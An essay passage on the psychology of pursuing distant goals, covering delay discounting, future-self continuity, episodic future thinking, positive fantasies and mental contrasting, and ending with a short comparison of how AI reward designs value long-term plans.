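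A personal rule can still help with such a goal by raising the stakes of each evening. In Ainslie's example, one forbidden snack hardly affects a dieter's weight but may badly damage her belief that she can keep to the diet. He also points out that people sometimes feel a slight rush of pleasure when something keeps them from a good habit. Someone who jogs every day may be glad of a storm because it lets her stay at home without breaking her rule. This suggests that she isn't running for enjoyment or to impress anyone at that moment.

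The same process can make a failure worse. Once the dieter has broken her rule, she has less reason to expect to keep it next time, and so less reason to resist now. Researchers call this the abstinence violation effect. After several failures, a person may give up trying to control their behavior in one area of life while keeping strict control elsewhere. People also look for exceptions they can allow themselves without undermining the rule, such as an evening off on a friend's birthday. Ainslie compares the result to common law, in which past decisions gradually determine what counts as a breach.

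### Seeing a career as part of oneself

A student who has studied every evening for a year may start to think of herself as a hard worker or a future doctor. In the psychologist Daphna Oyserman's theory of identity-based motivation, a future identity leads to action only if it comes to mind and seems relevant to the choice at hand. The identity also affects how people interpret difficulty. A student who thinks of herself as a future doctor may take a hard chemistry problem as a sign that the work is important, while another may decide that chemistry isn't for people like her.

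Mesmin Destin and Oyserman tested part of this in 2010 with middle-school pupils, mostly African American and from low-income families. Nearly all of them expected to go to college, but only about half imagined an adult life that depended on education, such as being a doctor or lawyer. These pupils' grades improved more over time than those of pupils who imagined careers in fields such as sport or entertainment. In a separate experiment, the researchers drew some pupils' attention to adult identities that depend on education and others' attention to ones that don't. The first group was eight times as likely to complete an extra-credit assignment at home. The experiment measured only one piece of homework, so it is weak evidence about persistence over years.

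In a longer study, Oyserman and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 264 eighth-graders to a programme about possible future selves or to a control group, and followed them for two years. Pupils in the programme had better grades and fewer absences than the control group. This is stronger evidence for lasting effects, but the programme also taught pupils to plan for obstacles, so identity may not have been the only cause.

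Thinking of a date in smaller units can also make a future identity seem closer. In 2015, Neil Lewis and Oyserman found that people planned to start saving four times sooner when retirement was described as 10,950 days away rather than 30 years, the same length of time. The researchers attributed this to people feeling more connected to their future selves, rather than to any change in how important retirement seemed. However, saving is much harder than planning to save, so people may not follow through.

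In related work, Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported in 2011 that survey questions about "being a voter", instead of "voting", raised turnout by 11 to 14 percentage points in two elections. Alan Gerber and colleagues tried the same change of wording in larger field experiments and found no effect. Bryan's group replied that the conditions had been different. Gerber's results suggest that a few words about identity are unlikely to change behaviour much, but they don't refute Oyserman's theory, which predicts that identities matter only in the right context.

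### Feeling connected to one's future self

If the student thinks of the doctor she will be at 33 as almost a stranger, she may not want to make sacrifices for her. In a study of "future self-continuity", Hal Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues (2009) asked people how similar they felt to themselves in ten years' time. People answered by choosing among pairs of circles that ranged from completely separate to almost completely overlapping. Those who chose more overlap discounted future money less. They also had more savings and other assets, even after the researchers took age and education into account.

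These were correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since people with savings may find it easier to imagine a future like the present. Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky (2011) therefore tried to change how connected people felt to their future selves. Some graduating students read that a person's identity changes a great deal after college, and others read that it stays much the same. All then chose between a $120 gift card soon and one worth up to $240 in a year. Those who read about great change were less willing to wait.

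Not every study has found that people who feel more connected to their future selves discount the future less. Shane Frederick reported in 2003 that how similar people expected to be to their future selves had no relation to how steeply they discounted. Bartels and Urminsky themselves later found that feeling connected to the future reduced people's spending only when they were also thinking about what else they could do with the money. Most of the supporting evidence comes from the groups that developed the idea, and the experiments measure choices over a few months or years.

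The findings also don't show how feeling connected to a future self motivates people. It might make a person give more weight to her future rewards. Or a student who sees the doctor she hopes to become as herself may be able to feel proud of that doctor now, so that the thought itself is rewarding. The choice of gift card would be the same in both cases.

### Wanting to be remembered

Some people work towards outcomes they know they won't live to see. Imagined approval can explain this, since a person can enjoy the thought of her grandchildren's gratitude while she is alive. Feeling connected to a future self can't explain it, because she will have died before the outcome arrives.

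Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber (2015) studied this wish to leave a good legacy in an experiment with about 300 Americans. Some participants wrote a short essay about how they wanted future generations to remember them. They then gave more of a possible bonus to an environmental charity than the other participants did, and expressed stronger intentions to protect the environment. The essay may have worked by making them imagine approval, but it may also have made them think about people who would be alive later, or about their own values.

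In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested similar ideas in a much larger experiment, which tried 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One asked participants to write a letter to a member of a future generation, and another was based on future self-continuity. The letter raised support for climate policy by 2.6%, more than any other intervention. But when participants could do a tedious task to have trees planted, none of the interventions increased how much work they did, and several reduced it.

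## How much delay still matters in human choices

Experiments show that people's choices depend on how far away an outcome is. The delay would hardly matter if people cared about distant goals only as ideas, or only for the pleasure and pride of imagining them. How much it matters varies with what people are waiting for, who they are and how the experimenter describes the wait.

### Measured discount rates

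At the typical discount rate for money, a k of 0.15 per year, a sum 15 years away keeps 31% of its value, and one 30 years away keeps 18%. An 18-year-old student who discounted a medical career 15 years away at this rate would give it nearly a third of its full value, which is easily enough to influence her.

How steeply people discount a delayed reward depends on what the reward is. In a 2007 study by Alexandra Rosati and colleagues that Ainslie cites, the same adults who wouldn't wait two minutes for extra food were far more patient when the reward was money. So the difference doesn't come from comparing impatient people with patient ones.

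People's discount rates also differ by a factor of hundreds. The table shows the effect of a narrower, hundredfold range around the typical rate for money.

| k per year | Value left after 15 years | Value left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 69% |
| 0.15 | 31% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 2% |

Differences in how steeply people discount delayed rewards are fairly stable. Peters and Büchel, in *The neural mechanisms of inter-temporal decision-making*, review studies in which people kept similar discount rates for months or years. In a study of twins, genes accounted for about 30% of the variation at age 12 and 50% at age 14. But circumstances also matter. When researchers tested pathological gamblers in a gambling setting and elsewhere, those who discounted most steeply in one setting generally did so in the other (a correlation of 0.88), but nearly all were more impatient in the gambling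 setting.

### Same delay, different description

Experimenters can make people more patient without changing when the money arrives. *Time in mind* (Kinley, 2023) lists several ways to do this, such as giving the date of the payment instead of the number of months until it comes, or pointing out that taking the money now means getting nothing later. People are also more willing to wait for a travel voucher than for the same value in cash. If discounting depended only on the amount and the delay, none of these differences would matter, so part of what experimenters measure as discounting must come from how people picture the options.

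This fits Ainslie's view that people's discounting of the far future is part of what they imagine. Besides the imaginary past prizes, he cites a study in which people's willingness to give money to someone fell along a hyperbola as that person became more socially distant, although nobody had to wait for anything. He thinks people pick up the hyperbolic pattern easily, perhaps by analogy, and could use an exponential one instead.

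The shared shape suggests a common process, but very different processes can produce a hyperbola, as the mixture of exponential neurons showed. The twin study doesn't settle the question either, because genes might affect an innate discount curve or how people think about the future.

### Imagining one's own future

Imagining a specific event in one's own future, such as a friend's wedding next summer, can make a person more patient. Psychologists call this episodic future thinking. In a 2010 study by Peters and Büchel, participants chose between sooner and later sums of money while words on the screen named events they expected in their own lives. These cues made them more patient. The effect was larger in people whose brains showed more joint activity in the prefrontal cortex and the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Roland Benoit and colleagues (2011) asked people to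 imagine what choosing the delayed sum would bring them, and this also increased patience.

*Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, a later meta-analysis by Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, combined 174 effect sizes from 48 articles about choices that affected money or health. On average, imagining the future made people more patient by 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). Assuming normal distributions, a randomly chosen person who had imagined the future would be more patient than a randomly chosen person who had not about 62% of the time. The estimate held up after a correction for publication bias. Benoit had also run one of the original experiments, so a separate meta-analysis is a useful check. *The effect of episodic future thinking on delay discounting* combined 40 independent studies and also found a medium-sized effect.

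An imagined future event doesn't seem to need the same date as the reward to make people more patient. O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018), in *Mix and Match*, divided 160 adults into groups that imagined future events or recalled recent ones. Some imagined events at the same delays as the rewards, and others at different delays. Imagining future events made people more patient than recalling recent ones, and matching the delays made no difference.

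In some of Kinley's experiments, a cue word appeared only alongside rewards due in 90 days. People who had imagined a future event valued those rewards more highly than the rest of their discount curve would predict. So the cue seems to affect the choice at hand more than it affects patience in general. We would expect this if value depends on which ideas are active when a person chooses. If so, a medical student can't count on having vividly imagined her career last month to motivate her now.

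### Guessing the purpose, and the effect of mood

Participants may become more patient because they guess what the experimenter wants. Someone who has just described her future and must then choose between money now and money later can easily see a connection. Among smokers tested online, those who imagined future events were better than the control group at working out the hypothesis. Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants in each study could have guessed its purpose, and concluded that guessing was unlikely to account for the effect. These ratings don't measure what participants suspected, but they make it less likely that the average effect comes only from participants trying to please the experimenter.

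The choice of control group also matters. *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology* (Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2019) notes that many studies ask the control group to recall recent events, which can mean events from 24 hours to 12 days ago. Remembering can lead people to think about the future, which would make the two groups more alike. But remembering alone doesn't reliably increase patience. *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) found that recalling past episodes reduced discounting on one common measure but not another, and a later experiment found no reduction compared with the control conditions. This suggests that thinking about the future matters, not just having something vivid in mind.

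*Imagining emotional events benefits future-oriented decisions* (Ballance, Tuen and colleagues, 2022) found that people became more patient after imagining future events, whether the events were positive, neutral or negative. The online study recruited 604 people, of whom 572 remained after exclusions. Each person made a set of choices, imagined one of the three kinds of event, and then made more choices. The positive group changed most, even after the researchers accounted for vividness and personal relevance. If imagining the future works by bringing pleasure forward, as in Loewenstein's model of savouring, then imagining unpleasant events should make people less patient, as some early studies found.

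Some of the change may have come from doing the task twice, but that can't explain why the positive group changed more than the others. Rösch and colleagues also found larger effects for positive events. But *Putting prospection into practice* describes an experiment by Lin and Epstein in which neutral and positive events worked about equally well. Pleasure probably adds to the effect, but people can become more patient without it.

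### A preview or a reminder

Imagining a future reward can make people more patient, but the sense of experiencing it in advance may not be the reason. The usual explanation is that imagining the reward gives a person a preview of it, so that she feels its full value now. If so, the effect should be larger when she simulates the experience more successfully. Rösch and colleagues found some support for this, since more vivid events had larger effects. But when Kinley turned the explanation into a mathematical model and ran several experiments, key predictions failed.

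Some people with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe can hardly imagine specific events in their own future. Rösch and colleagues report that these patients discount delayed money no more steeply than other people do, although cues to imagine the future don't make them more willing to wait. So a person can value a later reward without imagining a specific future event, perhaps by using general knowledge of what money buys. *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that future thinking works less well as a treatment for people with Alzheimer's disease, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, who may find it hard to imagine the future.

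Kinley suggests that the preview explanation may still hold for concrete rewards, such as a meal. With abstract rewards, the imagined scene acts more like a symbol that brings the reward to mind, and the person's motivation then depends on her beliefs and attitudes, including how she sees herself. When a student pictures herself on a hospital ward, the picture reminds her of a career she already values, rather than giving her a sample of 30 years of medical work. This is only a proposal, but it fits the idea of a learned value attached to concepts better than the preview explanation does.

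### Distant rewards seem less concrete

Construal level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope introduced in 1998, offers one reason people might need reminding. According to the theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. For example, they might think of next year's holiday as a chance to relax, but of tomorrow's as packing a suitcase and catching a taxi at five in the morning. If abstract rewards are less attractive than concrete ones, people would discount the future partly because they picture it vaguely.

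Lee, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *The Future is Less Concrete than the Present*, looked for this vagueness in brain activity. They first scanned 24 people imagining 32 future scenarios, some concrete and some abstract, with pleasant and unpleasant ones in both groups. From these scans they built a decoder, a statistical formula that turns a pattern of brain activity into a concreteness score. When tested on people whose scans weren't used to build it, the decoder scored a concrete scenario higher than an abstract one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It distinguished pleasant from unpleasant scenarios only 51% of the time, so it wasn't simply measuring how much people liked what they imagined.

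They then applied the decoder to two existing sets of scans. In the first, 39 people stated how much money now would be worth as much to them as $75 in 14 to 364 days. In the second, 166 people chose between $20 now and a larger sum in 20 to 180 days.

| Task | Participants | Average correlation between delay and concreteness score |
|---|---|---|
| Stating an equivalent amount | 39 | −0.069 |
| Choosing between two sums | 166 | −0.050 |

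The score fell with delay in both tasks. In the second, it wasn't significantly related to the size of the delayed sum, which again suggests that it wasn't measuring value. But delay accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores from trial to trial.

The true relation between delay and concreteness may be stronger, because the decoder's scores are noisy and had a correlation of only 0.16 with people's own ratings of concreteness. If the decoder worked equally well in the money tasks, and if delay affected its scores only through concreteness, the correlation between delay and concreteness would be about −0.069/0.16 = −0.43 in the first task and −0.31 in the second. Nobody knows whether either assumption holds. The results also show only that vagueness and patience change together as the delay grows, not that vagueness made anyone less patient.

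The behavioural evidence for construal level theory is disputed. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction in a 2015 meta-analysis, but Maximilian Maier and colleagues argued in 2022 that publication bias had substantially inflated both the effect and the evidence for it. The brain study is therefore useful as a separate kind of evidence, but it's too weak to settle the dispute.

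In their 2025 review *Beyond impulse control*, Kapetaniou and Soutschek use construal theory to reinterpret what the prefrontal cortex does when people choose a later reward. They propose that it keeps and updates the value of abstract future rewards in working memory, whereas many researchers assumed that it holds back the impulse to take the immediate reward. Patience correlates with working memory but has little relation to how well people suppress automatic responses in other tasks. In their view, making a future reward more concrete takes mental effort.

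Kapetaniou and Soutschek also cite experiments on the temporo-parietal junction, a region that seems to help people simulate future events. Disrupting it made people less patient and weakened the brain's signals for delayed rewards, even though no cues had prompted them to imagine anything. This suggests that people simulate the future spontaneously when they choose. The amnesic patients show that such simulation needn't consist of detailed personal scenes. Kapetaniou and Soutschek present their account as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

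### How delay can matter without a discount factor

Byrnes's circuit has no built-in discount for delay (γ is 1), but delay can still lower the value of an idea by making it vaguer. If delay halves the activation of every concept in the idea of being a doctor, the idea's value falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

Vagueness can also have the opposite effect. If construal level theory is right, distance should blur practical details more than the main purpose. Suppose that helping people, being respected and a secure income keep 80% of their activation, while working at night keeps only 20%. With the same weights as before, the value is

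V = 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66

The medical career is now slightly more attractive from a distance than it would be close up. This could explain why people agree to things months ahead and regret it when the time comes. It also means that a faint goal doesn't always motivate weakly, and that a student may want medicine less as the night shifts approach.

Delay can also matter because it makes an outcome less certain. Suppose something could prevent an outcome at a constant rate of h per year, so its chance of surviving D years is e^(−hD). The person doesn't know h, but thinks low rates are more likely than high ones, with density (1/k)e^(−h/k). Averaging over the possible rates, as with the mixture of neurons, gives a chance of survival of 1/(1 + kD). Peter Sozou made this argument in 1998. The curve flattens because an outcome that has survived for many years probably has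 a low risk.

If k is 0.15 per year, $4,000 today is worth the same as $10,000 in ten years. A person who cares about later money exactly as much as money now would still value the two equally if she suspected an average risk of 15% per year that the later payment would fall through. Experimenters usually mean the payment to be certain, so the suspicion would have to be a habit people bring with them. Such a habit would be reasonable for a career, since a student may fail her exams, fall ill or change her mind.

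In Kinley's model, a system that plans ahead competes with one that repeats what has worked before. Each step of waiting carries a small risk of losing the reward, so as the delay grows, the planning system's estimate of the reward's value becomes less certain and the system has less influence on the choice. Imagining the future reduces this uncertainty and gives the planning system more influence. With suitable settings, the model can produce arbitrarily shallow discounting, so its ability to reproduce patient choices is weak evidence that people choose this way.

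Vagueness and uncertainty would need different remedies. A student whose future career seems vague might benefit from a week on a hospital ward, while one who doubts that she will qualify might benefit more from good exam results. Telling them to be more patient would not change either problem.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some goals may be less sensitive to delay than money is. Hammad Sheikh, Jeremy Ginges and Scott Atran (2013) studied Israelis' and Palestinians' sacred values, which people refuse to exchange for material benefits. They reported that people were less inclined to discount sacred values for delay than ordinary values.

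Refusing to trade a distant goal for any immediate reward fits the idea that people can value a goal regardless of its date, but the refusal may partly reflect how researchers define discounting. To measure the discount rate k for money, an experimenter looks for an immediate amount that a person finds as good as the later one. If she rejects every amount, k is undefined. She may still prefer to see the goal achieved next year rather than in 50 years. A refusal to trade in an interview also doesn't show how much work a person will do for the goal over the next decade.

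Few people treat a medical career as sacred in this sense, but a student may have a similar attitude toward part of it, such as her promise to a dying parent that she would become a doctor.

### What choices about money can show

Lee and colleagues cite studies in which people's patience when choosing between sums of money predicted their educational attainment, personal finances, and drug and alcohol abuse. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect the effect of people's circumstances on their patience. For example, it is easier to wait for $100 when the rent is paid.

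The experiments show that delay affects value and that a few words on a screen can change how much, but they give little basis for estimating the discount rate for a career. According to Ainslie, studies with real money cover weeks or months, and those that cover years or decades use imaginary sums, so a person who says she would wait ten years for $10,000 doesn't have to wait. Kapetaniou and Soutschek add that most of these tasks involve "cold" decisions. It is still unclear whether the same brain mechanisms handle "hot" ones, which usually involve primary rewards such as food. A tired student choosing between studying anatomy and sleeping faces something closer to a hot decision.

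Money also comes as a single payment that requires no effort while the person waits. A career takes years of effort, and some of its rewards, such as interesting work and the respect of colleagues, begin before the training ends. A single discount rate can't describe all of this, even if it accurately describes how delay reduces the value of the final salary.

In most experiments, a participant who chooses the later sum can't change her mind when she next feels tempted, whereas a medical student can leave at any time. Kinley describes a student who sees the value of starting assignments early next semester but spends the time with friends once the semester begins. Asking an 18-year-old how much she values a medical career would reveal only her preference before such temptations arise. To learn how delay affects her pursuit of that career, researchers would have to ask her again before exams,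 after night shifts and when a friend offers her a better-paid job.

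## When imagining a goal replaces pursuing it

A medical student can enjoy imagining her future career without studying for it, so the career itself can tempt her away from her books. If thinking about a goal is rewarding, people should be content to imagine it instead of pursuing it. Byrnes and Ainslie each explain why people usually pursue their goals anyway, though several experiments suggest that imagining a goal sometimes does replace pursuing it.

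### Cake and the cash machine

Eli Tyre, a reader of Byrnes's series, pointed out that vividly daydreaming about cake probably activates the concept "eating cake" more than looking for a cash machine does, even though the search is more likely to lead to cake. If the concept has a weight of 0.5, and the daydream activates it at 0.9 and the search at 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.45 for the daydream and 0.10 for the search. Someone choosing by that sum would never look for the cash machine.

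According to Byrnes, the value function learns to use signals that distinguish workable plans from fantasies. Such signals must exist, he argues, because people can tell whether they are planning or fantasizing. Fantasizing about something keeps some value because it sometimes leads directly to planning it, but it has less value than a workable plan for the same thing. Some fantasies are also rewarding in themselves, because innate circuitry can respond to a thought.

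A formula shows when the fantasy would win. Suppose it turns into a plan worth P with probability q, and otherwise ends with whatever innate signal R the imagining triggers. Under Byrnes's rule of predicting the next override, its value is

V(fantasy) = qP + (1 − q)R

With q at 0.1, P at 0.6 and R at zero, the fantasy is worth 0.06, a tenth as much as the plan. With R at 0.3, it is worth 0.33. The fantasy is worth more than the plan only if R is greater than P. This is unlikely for cake, because eating it is much better than imagining it, but quite likely for a student facing an evening of anatomy revision. If tedium has reduced P to 0.2 and picturing the ward gives an R of 0.3, the daydream is worth 0.29 and she daydreams instead of revising.

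In January 2026, Byrnes rewrote this part of his post so that it no longer commits him to a particular view of what makes a thought seem real. He called the earlier version dubious but said his overall account didn't depend on it.

The reply depends on people getting enough practice. A child has thousands of chances to learn that thinking about a biscuit is different from going to the kitchen to get one. But nobody carries out many 15-year plans, so the value function has to judge career plans using what it learned from short tasks. As a result, "I'll apply next year" may seem like a workable plan for several years in a row.

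Byrnes also points out that people can't decide what their value function will predict, because only innate circuitry trains it. He sees this as a defence against wireheading, in which an agent triggers its own reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The defence is incomplete, since people can still choose what to think about.

### Why thoughts stay on one subject

Another reader asked why people don't drift from thinking about cake to thinking about lying under a weighted blanket, and never get anything done. Byrnes answered that the more appealing thought depends on whether the person is hungry or tired. A plan to get under the blanket right now has an advantage over both thoughts because it is immediate. But once the person is under it, the thought of the blanket doesn't hold their attention for long. Most of the pleasure comes from getting in, and then their mind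 wanders, partly out of boredom.

This could keep someone thinking about one subject for an afternoon, since changing the subject usually means giving up a plan for musing. It is less convincing as an explanation of how someone pursues a career. Every evening for 15 years, the student's plan for dinner will be more immediate than her plan to qualify as a doctor, so she will stop thinking about medicine thousands of times, and something will have to bring her back to it.

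### Rewards that go stale

Ainslie argues that daydreams tend to lose to other rewards because people can have them whenever they like, and rewards that are so freely available soon go stale. He traces the idea to the psychologist Raymond Dodge, who wrote in 1917 about how people tire of popular songs and good jokes. Dodge called this fatigue, but Ainslie thinks the term combined two processes. Someone who is bored after several puzzles in a row may be keen again after a rest, but a joke she knows by heart never regains its first effect because she can anticipate the ending.

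Hyperbolic discounting explains why people spoil their own fantasies. Suppose the student imagines saving a patient's life. Skipping straight to the rescue brings a reward of 1, while letting the suspense build for five minutes would bring 4. With a discount rate of 1 per minute, waiting is worth 4/(1 + 5) = 0.67, so she skips. Ten minutes earlier, she would have preferred to wait, valuing skipping at 1/11 = 0.09 and waiting at 4/16 = 0.25. At the cinema she has to wait for the rescue, but in a daydream she can skip to it at any time, so the story soon stops exciting her.

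Ainslie speculates that children discover this through fantasy play and learn to save the reward for particular occasions. The best occasions are rare and surprising. A live match is more exciting than a recorded one whose score the viewer already knows. In a 2005 experiment that Ainslie cites, people enjoyed an unexplained gift more than one that was explained immediately.

A solitaire player who is one illegal move away from winning could make the move, and nobody would know. Ainslie argues that she usually doesn't because she has learned that cheating makes the game matter less, which reduces the reward from later wins. A student does something similar to cheating if she fails an exam and then decides that it was never a proper test of a future doctor. She feels better that evening, but the next exam will matter less to her, even if she passes it.

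A person can follow these rules strictly and still achieve nothing outside the fantasy. Ainslie's example is J. Henry Waugh, the hero of a 1968 novel by Robert Coover. Henry is a lonely accountant who lives for a baseball league that he plays by himself with dice. When a rare throw kills his favourite player, he badly wants to cheat, and the crisis overwhelms his life. The game stays rewarding because he can't control the dice, but it never motivates him to pursue anything outside it. This fictional case shows what the theory allows, but isn't evidence for it.

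The same problem affects practical goals, but less strongly. Ainslie notes that a milestone can become more attractive than the goal it was meant to serve, as when a student prefers good grades to mastering the subject. People may also make a task less efficient to keep it exciting. Someone who is habitually almost late may claim to be saving time when she enjoys the risk of being late. She has a motive not to notice this, because if she admitted it, the rush would become just a game.

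### How a goal stops mattering

Ainslie warns that importance built up in this way can drift or collapse. If the student has a dull term and cares a little less about her exams, she has reason to expect less from the next term, so she puts less into it and finds it duller still. Each drop in interest can lead to another without any bad news about medicine, whereas an ordinary secondary reinforcer should keep its value as long as the rewards it predicts keep coming.

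Many abandoned projects fit this description. Suppose a man spends his weekends restoring a boat so that he can sail it round the world. If he realises he will never make the voyage, he may stop within a week, although sanding the hull is no more tedious than before. Ainslie expects people to lose interest in activities that seem pointless, except those that have come to matter in their own right after many years. A man who has worked on his boat for 20 years may therefore carry on after giving up the voyage, much as Allport's retired sailor still longs for the sea.

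People can lose a vocation through success as well as failure. A surgeon who has done the same operation 2,000 times can anticipate every step, so she may need harder cases to stay interested, just as children move on from noughts and crosses to draughts and chess. More intense experiences can also make a career seem trivial. Ainslie mentions war veterans who struggle to take civilian work seriously, and he thinks drugs, gambling and video games can make future prospects matter less to people.

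But people also leave careers because they are depressed, exhausted or have discovered that they dislike the work. In TD learning, bad experiences would be enough to reduce a goal's value. A sudden loss of interest with no bad experience and no news about the outcome would support Ainslie's account, but his evidence consists of examples, none of which rules out these other causes.

### Positive fantasies and later effort

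The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has spent decades studying whether pleasant fantasies reduce effort. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) distinguished between expecting success, which means judging it likely, and fantasising about it, which means enjoying images of it. They measured both in four groups and followed up two weeks to two years later.

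In the first study, German students looking for work rated their chances of finding a suitable job and reported how often they had positive and negative thoughts about it. In the other three, participants completed unfinished stories, such as one in which they walk over to see their exam results, and rated how positive and negative their thoughts had been. The table gives one outcome from each study. The first two columns of correlations separate the effects of expectations and fantasies, while the last column does not adjust for expectations.

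| Participants and follow-up | Outcome | Expectations | Positive fantasies | Positive fantasies, ignoring expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 job seekers, two years | Job offers | 0.41 | −0.39 | −0.26 |
| 77 students with a crush, five months | Starting a relationship | 0.55 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| 117 psychology students, six weeks | Improvement in grade | 0.21 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| 51 hip-replacement patients, two weeks | Movement in the hip | 0.27 | −0.43 | −0.37 |

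People who expected success did better, while those with more positive fantasies did worse, sent out fewer job applications and studied less. Lower effort explained a significant part of the link between fantasies and results only among the psychology students.

These are correlations, and a third factor such as a dislike of effort could make people both fantasise more and work less. The job study lost more than half of its 83 participants. The hip study is stronger evidence, because physical therapists rated the patients' recovery and the result held after accounting for sex, weight and the condition of the hip before surgery. Oddly, the patients' own ratings of the positivity of their thoughts predicted recovery, but independent ratings of how idealised their stories were did not.

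Oettingen and Mayer expect fantasies to do harm only when a goal is hard to reach. When someone only has to reach for a piece of cake or choose between two available options, a pleasant image should be enough to make her act. This would explain why imagining the future makes people more patient in experiments with money, where choosing the later sum takes no further effort. A student's daydreams about medicine could therefore help her choose the course but then make her study less.

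### Assigning fantasies at random

Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, tested whether fantasies cause the loss of effort. In their first experiment, 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, while the others questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 mmHg in the first group and rose by 0.2 mmHg in the second. In another experiment, 50 students imagined either winning a $200 essay prize or failing to win it. Those who imagined winning felt less energetic, averaging 2.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.75 for those who imagined failing.

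In a third experiment, students imagined either that everything in the coming week would go really well or whatever came to mind about the week. The first group felt less energetic straight away. A week later, the 40 students who returned rated how well they had coped, and the first group's average was lower, at 5.74 against 6.57. These averages are strange if the scales ran from 1 to 7, as Kappes and Oettingen report. Given the reported spread, nearly everyone in the second group would have had to answer close to 7 and one or two close to 1. The result also relies on the students' own ratings and only just reached statistical significance.

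The last experiment tested whether fantasies reduce energy most when they concern something a person currently wants. Eighty students who hadn't eaten or drunk for at least four hours ate salty crackers, and half of them could then drink as much water as they liked. Each student imagined either getting an A in an exam or drinking a glass of iced water.

| | Change in blood pressure after imagining an A | Change after imagining iced water |
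|---|---|---|
| Students who had drunk water | −7.1 mmHg | −1.6 mmHg |
| Students who were still thirsty | 0.0 mmHg | −4.5 mmHg |

The results suggest that people briefly respond to an imagined success as if they had achieved it. If any pleasant image relaxed people, both fantasies should have lowered blood pressure in both groups, and they did not. Imagining a career may therefore fail to sustain the work it requires, because the fantasy would reduce energy most in the students who want the career most.

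Still, the blood pressure experiments measured a few minutes of bodily arousal, not work. Most of the effects were small, and several barely reached statistical significance, which makes them less likely to replicate.

Oettingen and Reininger (2016) add that a fantasy doesn't satisfy the need behind it. Someone who daydreams about cake is still hungry afterwards and will soon feel it, but a student who daydreams about being a doctor has no comparable reminder that her need is unmet.

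### Thinking about the obstacles as well

Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which a person imagines the desired future and then thinks about what stands in the way. The student might picture the ward and then the chemistry exam she is likely to fail. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues, 2005) found that mental contrasting made people's commitment depend more closely on their expectations of success. A student who doubts that she can qualify may therefore become less committed.

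The evidence for that second effect has weakened. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat a 2012 study of mental contrasting, published by Milyavskaya and colleagues in 2026. Among people with low expectations, those who used mental contrasting did not differ significantly from those who did an unrelated exercise. This casts doubt on whether the method helps people give up unpromising goals, but it doesn't bear on whether the method helps them pursue promising ones.

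On Byrnes's account, the method might work because thinking about the chemistry exam just after picturing the ward could turn a fantasy into a plan, which would raise q in the formula. But if the obstacle seems too great, the plan will have little value and the student may go back to daydreaming.

### Telling people about a goal

Other people's attention can also make someone feel successful too early. In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) studied intentions that serve an identity, such as a law student's intention to read law periodicals regularly to become a lawyer. In three experiments, participants did less to carry out such intentions when someone else had noticed the intentions than when nobody had. One experiment followed participants for a week, and the others gave them opportunities to act in the laboratory.

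The effect appeared in people strongly committed to the identity but not in those weakly committed to it. In a fourth experiment, Gollwitzer and colleagues found that when others noticed participants' intentions, the participants felt already closer to being the person they wanted to become. If this is right, Approval Reward can work against a long plan as well as for it. A student whose relatives already call her "the doctor" may get much of the reward without studying.

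It isn't clear how general the effect is. After reading about the question, Glessmer (2025) concludes in her blog post *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?* that there is no answer yet. The finding also seems to conflict with Byrnes's example of someone who saves for a car and tells her friends about her progress. The two may be compatible, because her friends admire money she has already saved, whereas the law student's audience has heard only what he intends to do.

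### What keeps the thought tied to the outcome

The student is more likely to keep working if she can't get the full reward just by imagining her goal. Exams help because someone else sets and marks them. Approval helps if it comes from people who know how much she has done, such as a tutor who reads her work, but it may do harm if it comes from relatives who admire her ambition. Flattering thoughts about herself can also help if she has to act to live up to them. Byrnes gives the example of a person who feels sick but still phones to order next week's cake because she likes to think of herself as someone with foresight. If she hung up without ordering, she could no longer think of herself that way.

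A plan loses value as its next step becomes more unpleasant, while the daydream takes no more effort than before, so breaking the work into smaller steps should make the daydream less attractive by comparison. The student also has to keep treating bad results as bad, or good results will stop meaning anything to her.

Even then, her reward depends more on the next exam than on the career. She would find an exam on useless facts just as rewarding if she believed in it. The people who design the course therefore largely determine whether 15 years of such rewards produce a good doctor.

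## What sets the time horizon of an AI that values plans

The people who design a medical course influence what kind of doctor a student becomes, because her rewards depend on their exams. Engineers have more control over an AI, since they can choose both its rewards and how it learns from them. One of these choices is the discount factor, which can fully determine how much distant outcomes motivate the AI or hardly matter, depending on the design.

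Suppose an AI with a time constant of one day can either take 1 unit of reward now or start a plan with a 50% chance of bringing 100 units in 20 years. All the numbers in this comparison are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows what the plan is worth to the AI under three designs, each based on a mechanism proposed for people.

| What the AI values | Plan due in 20 years | Same plan due in 200 years | Choice at 20 years |
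|---|---|---|---|
| Moments | About 10^(−3,171) | About 10^(−31,724) | 1 unit now |
| Concepts | 2.5 | 2.5, if it seems as real and as likely to succeed | The plan |
| The thought of the plan | 1.58 | 1.58 | The plan |

### A critic over moments

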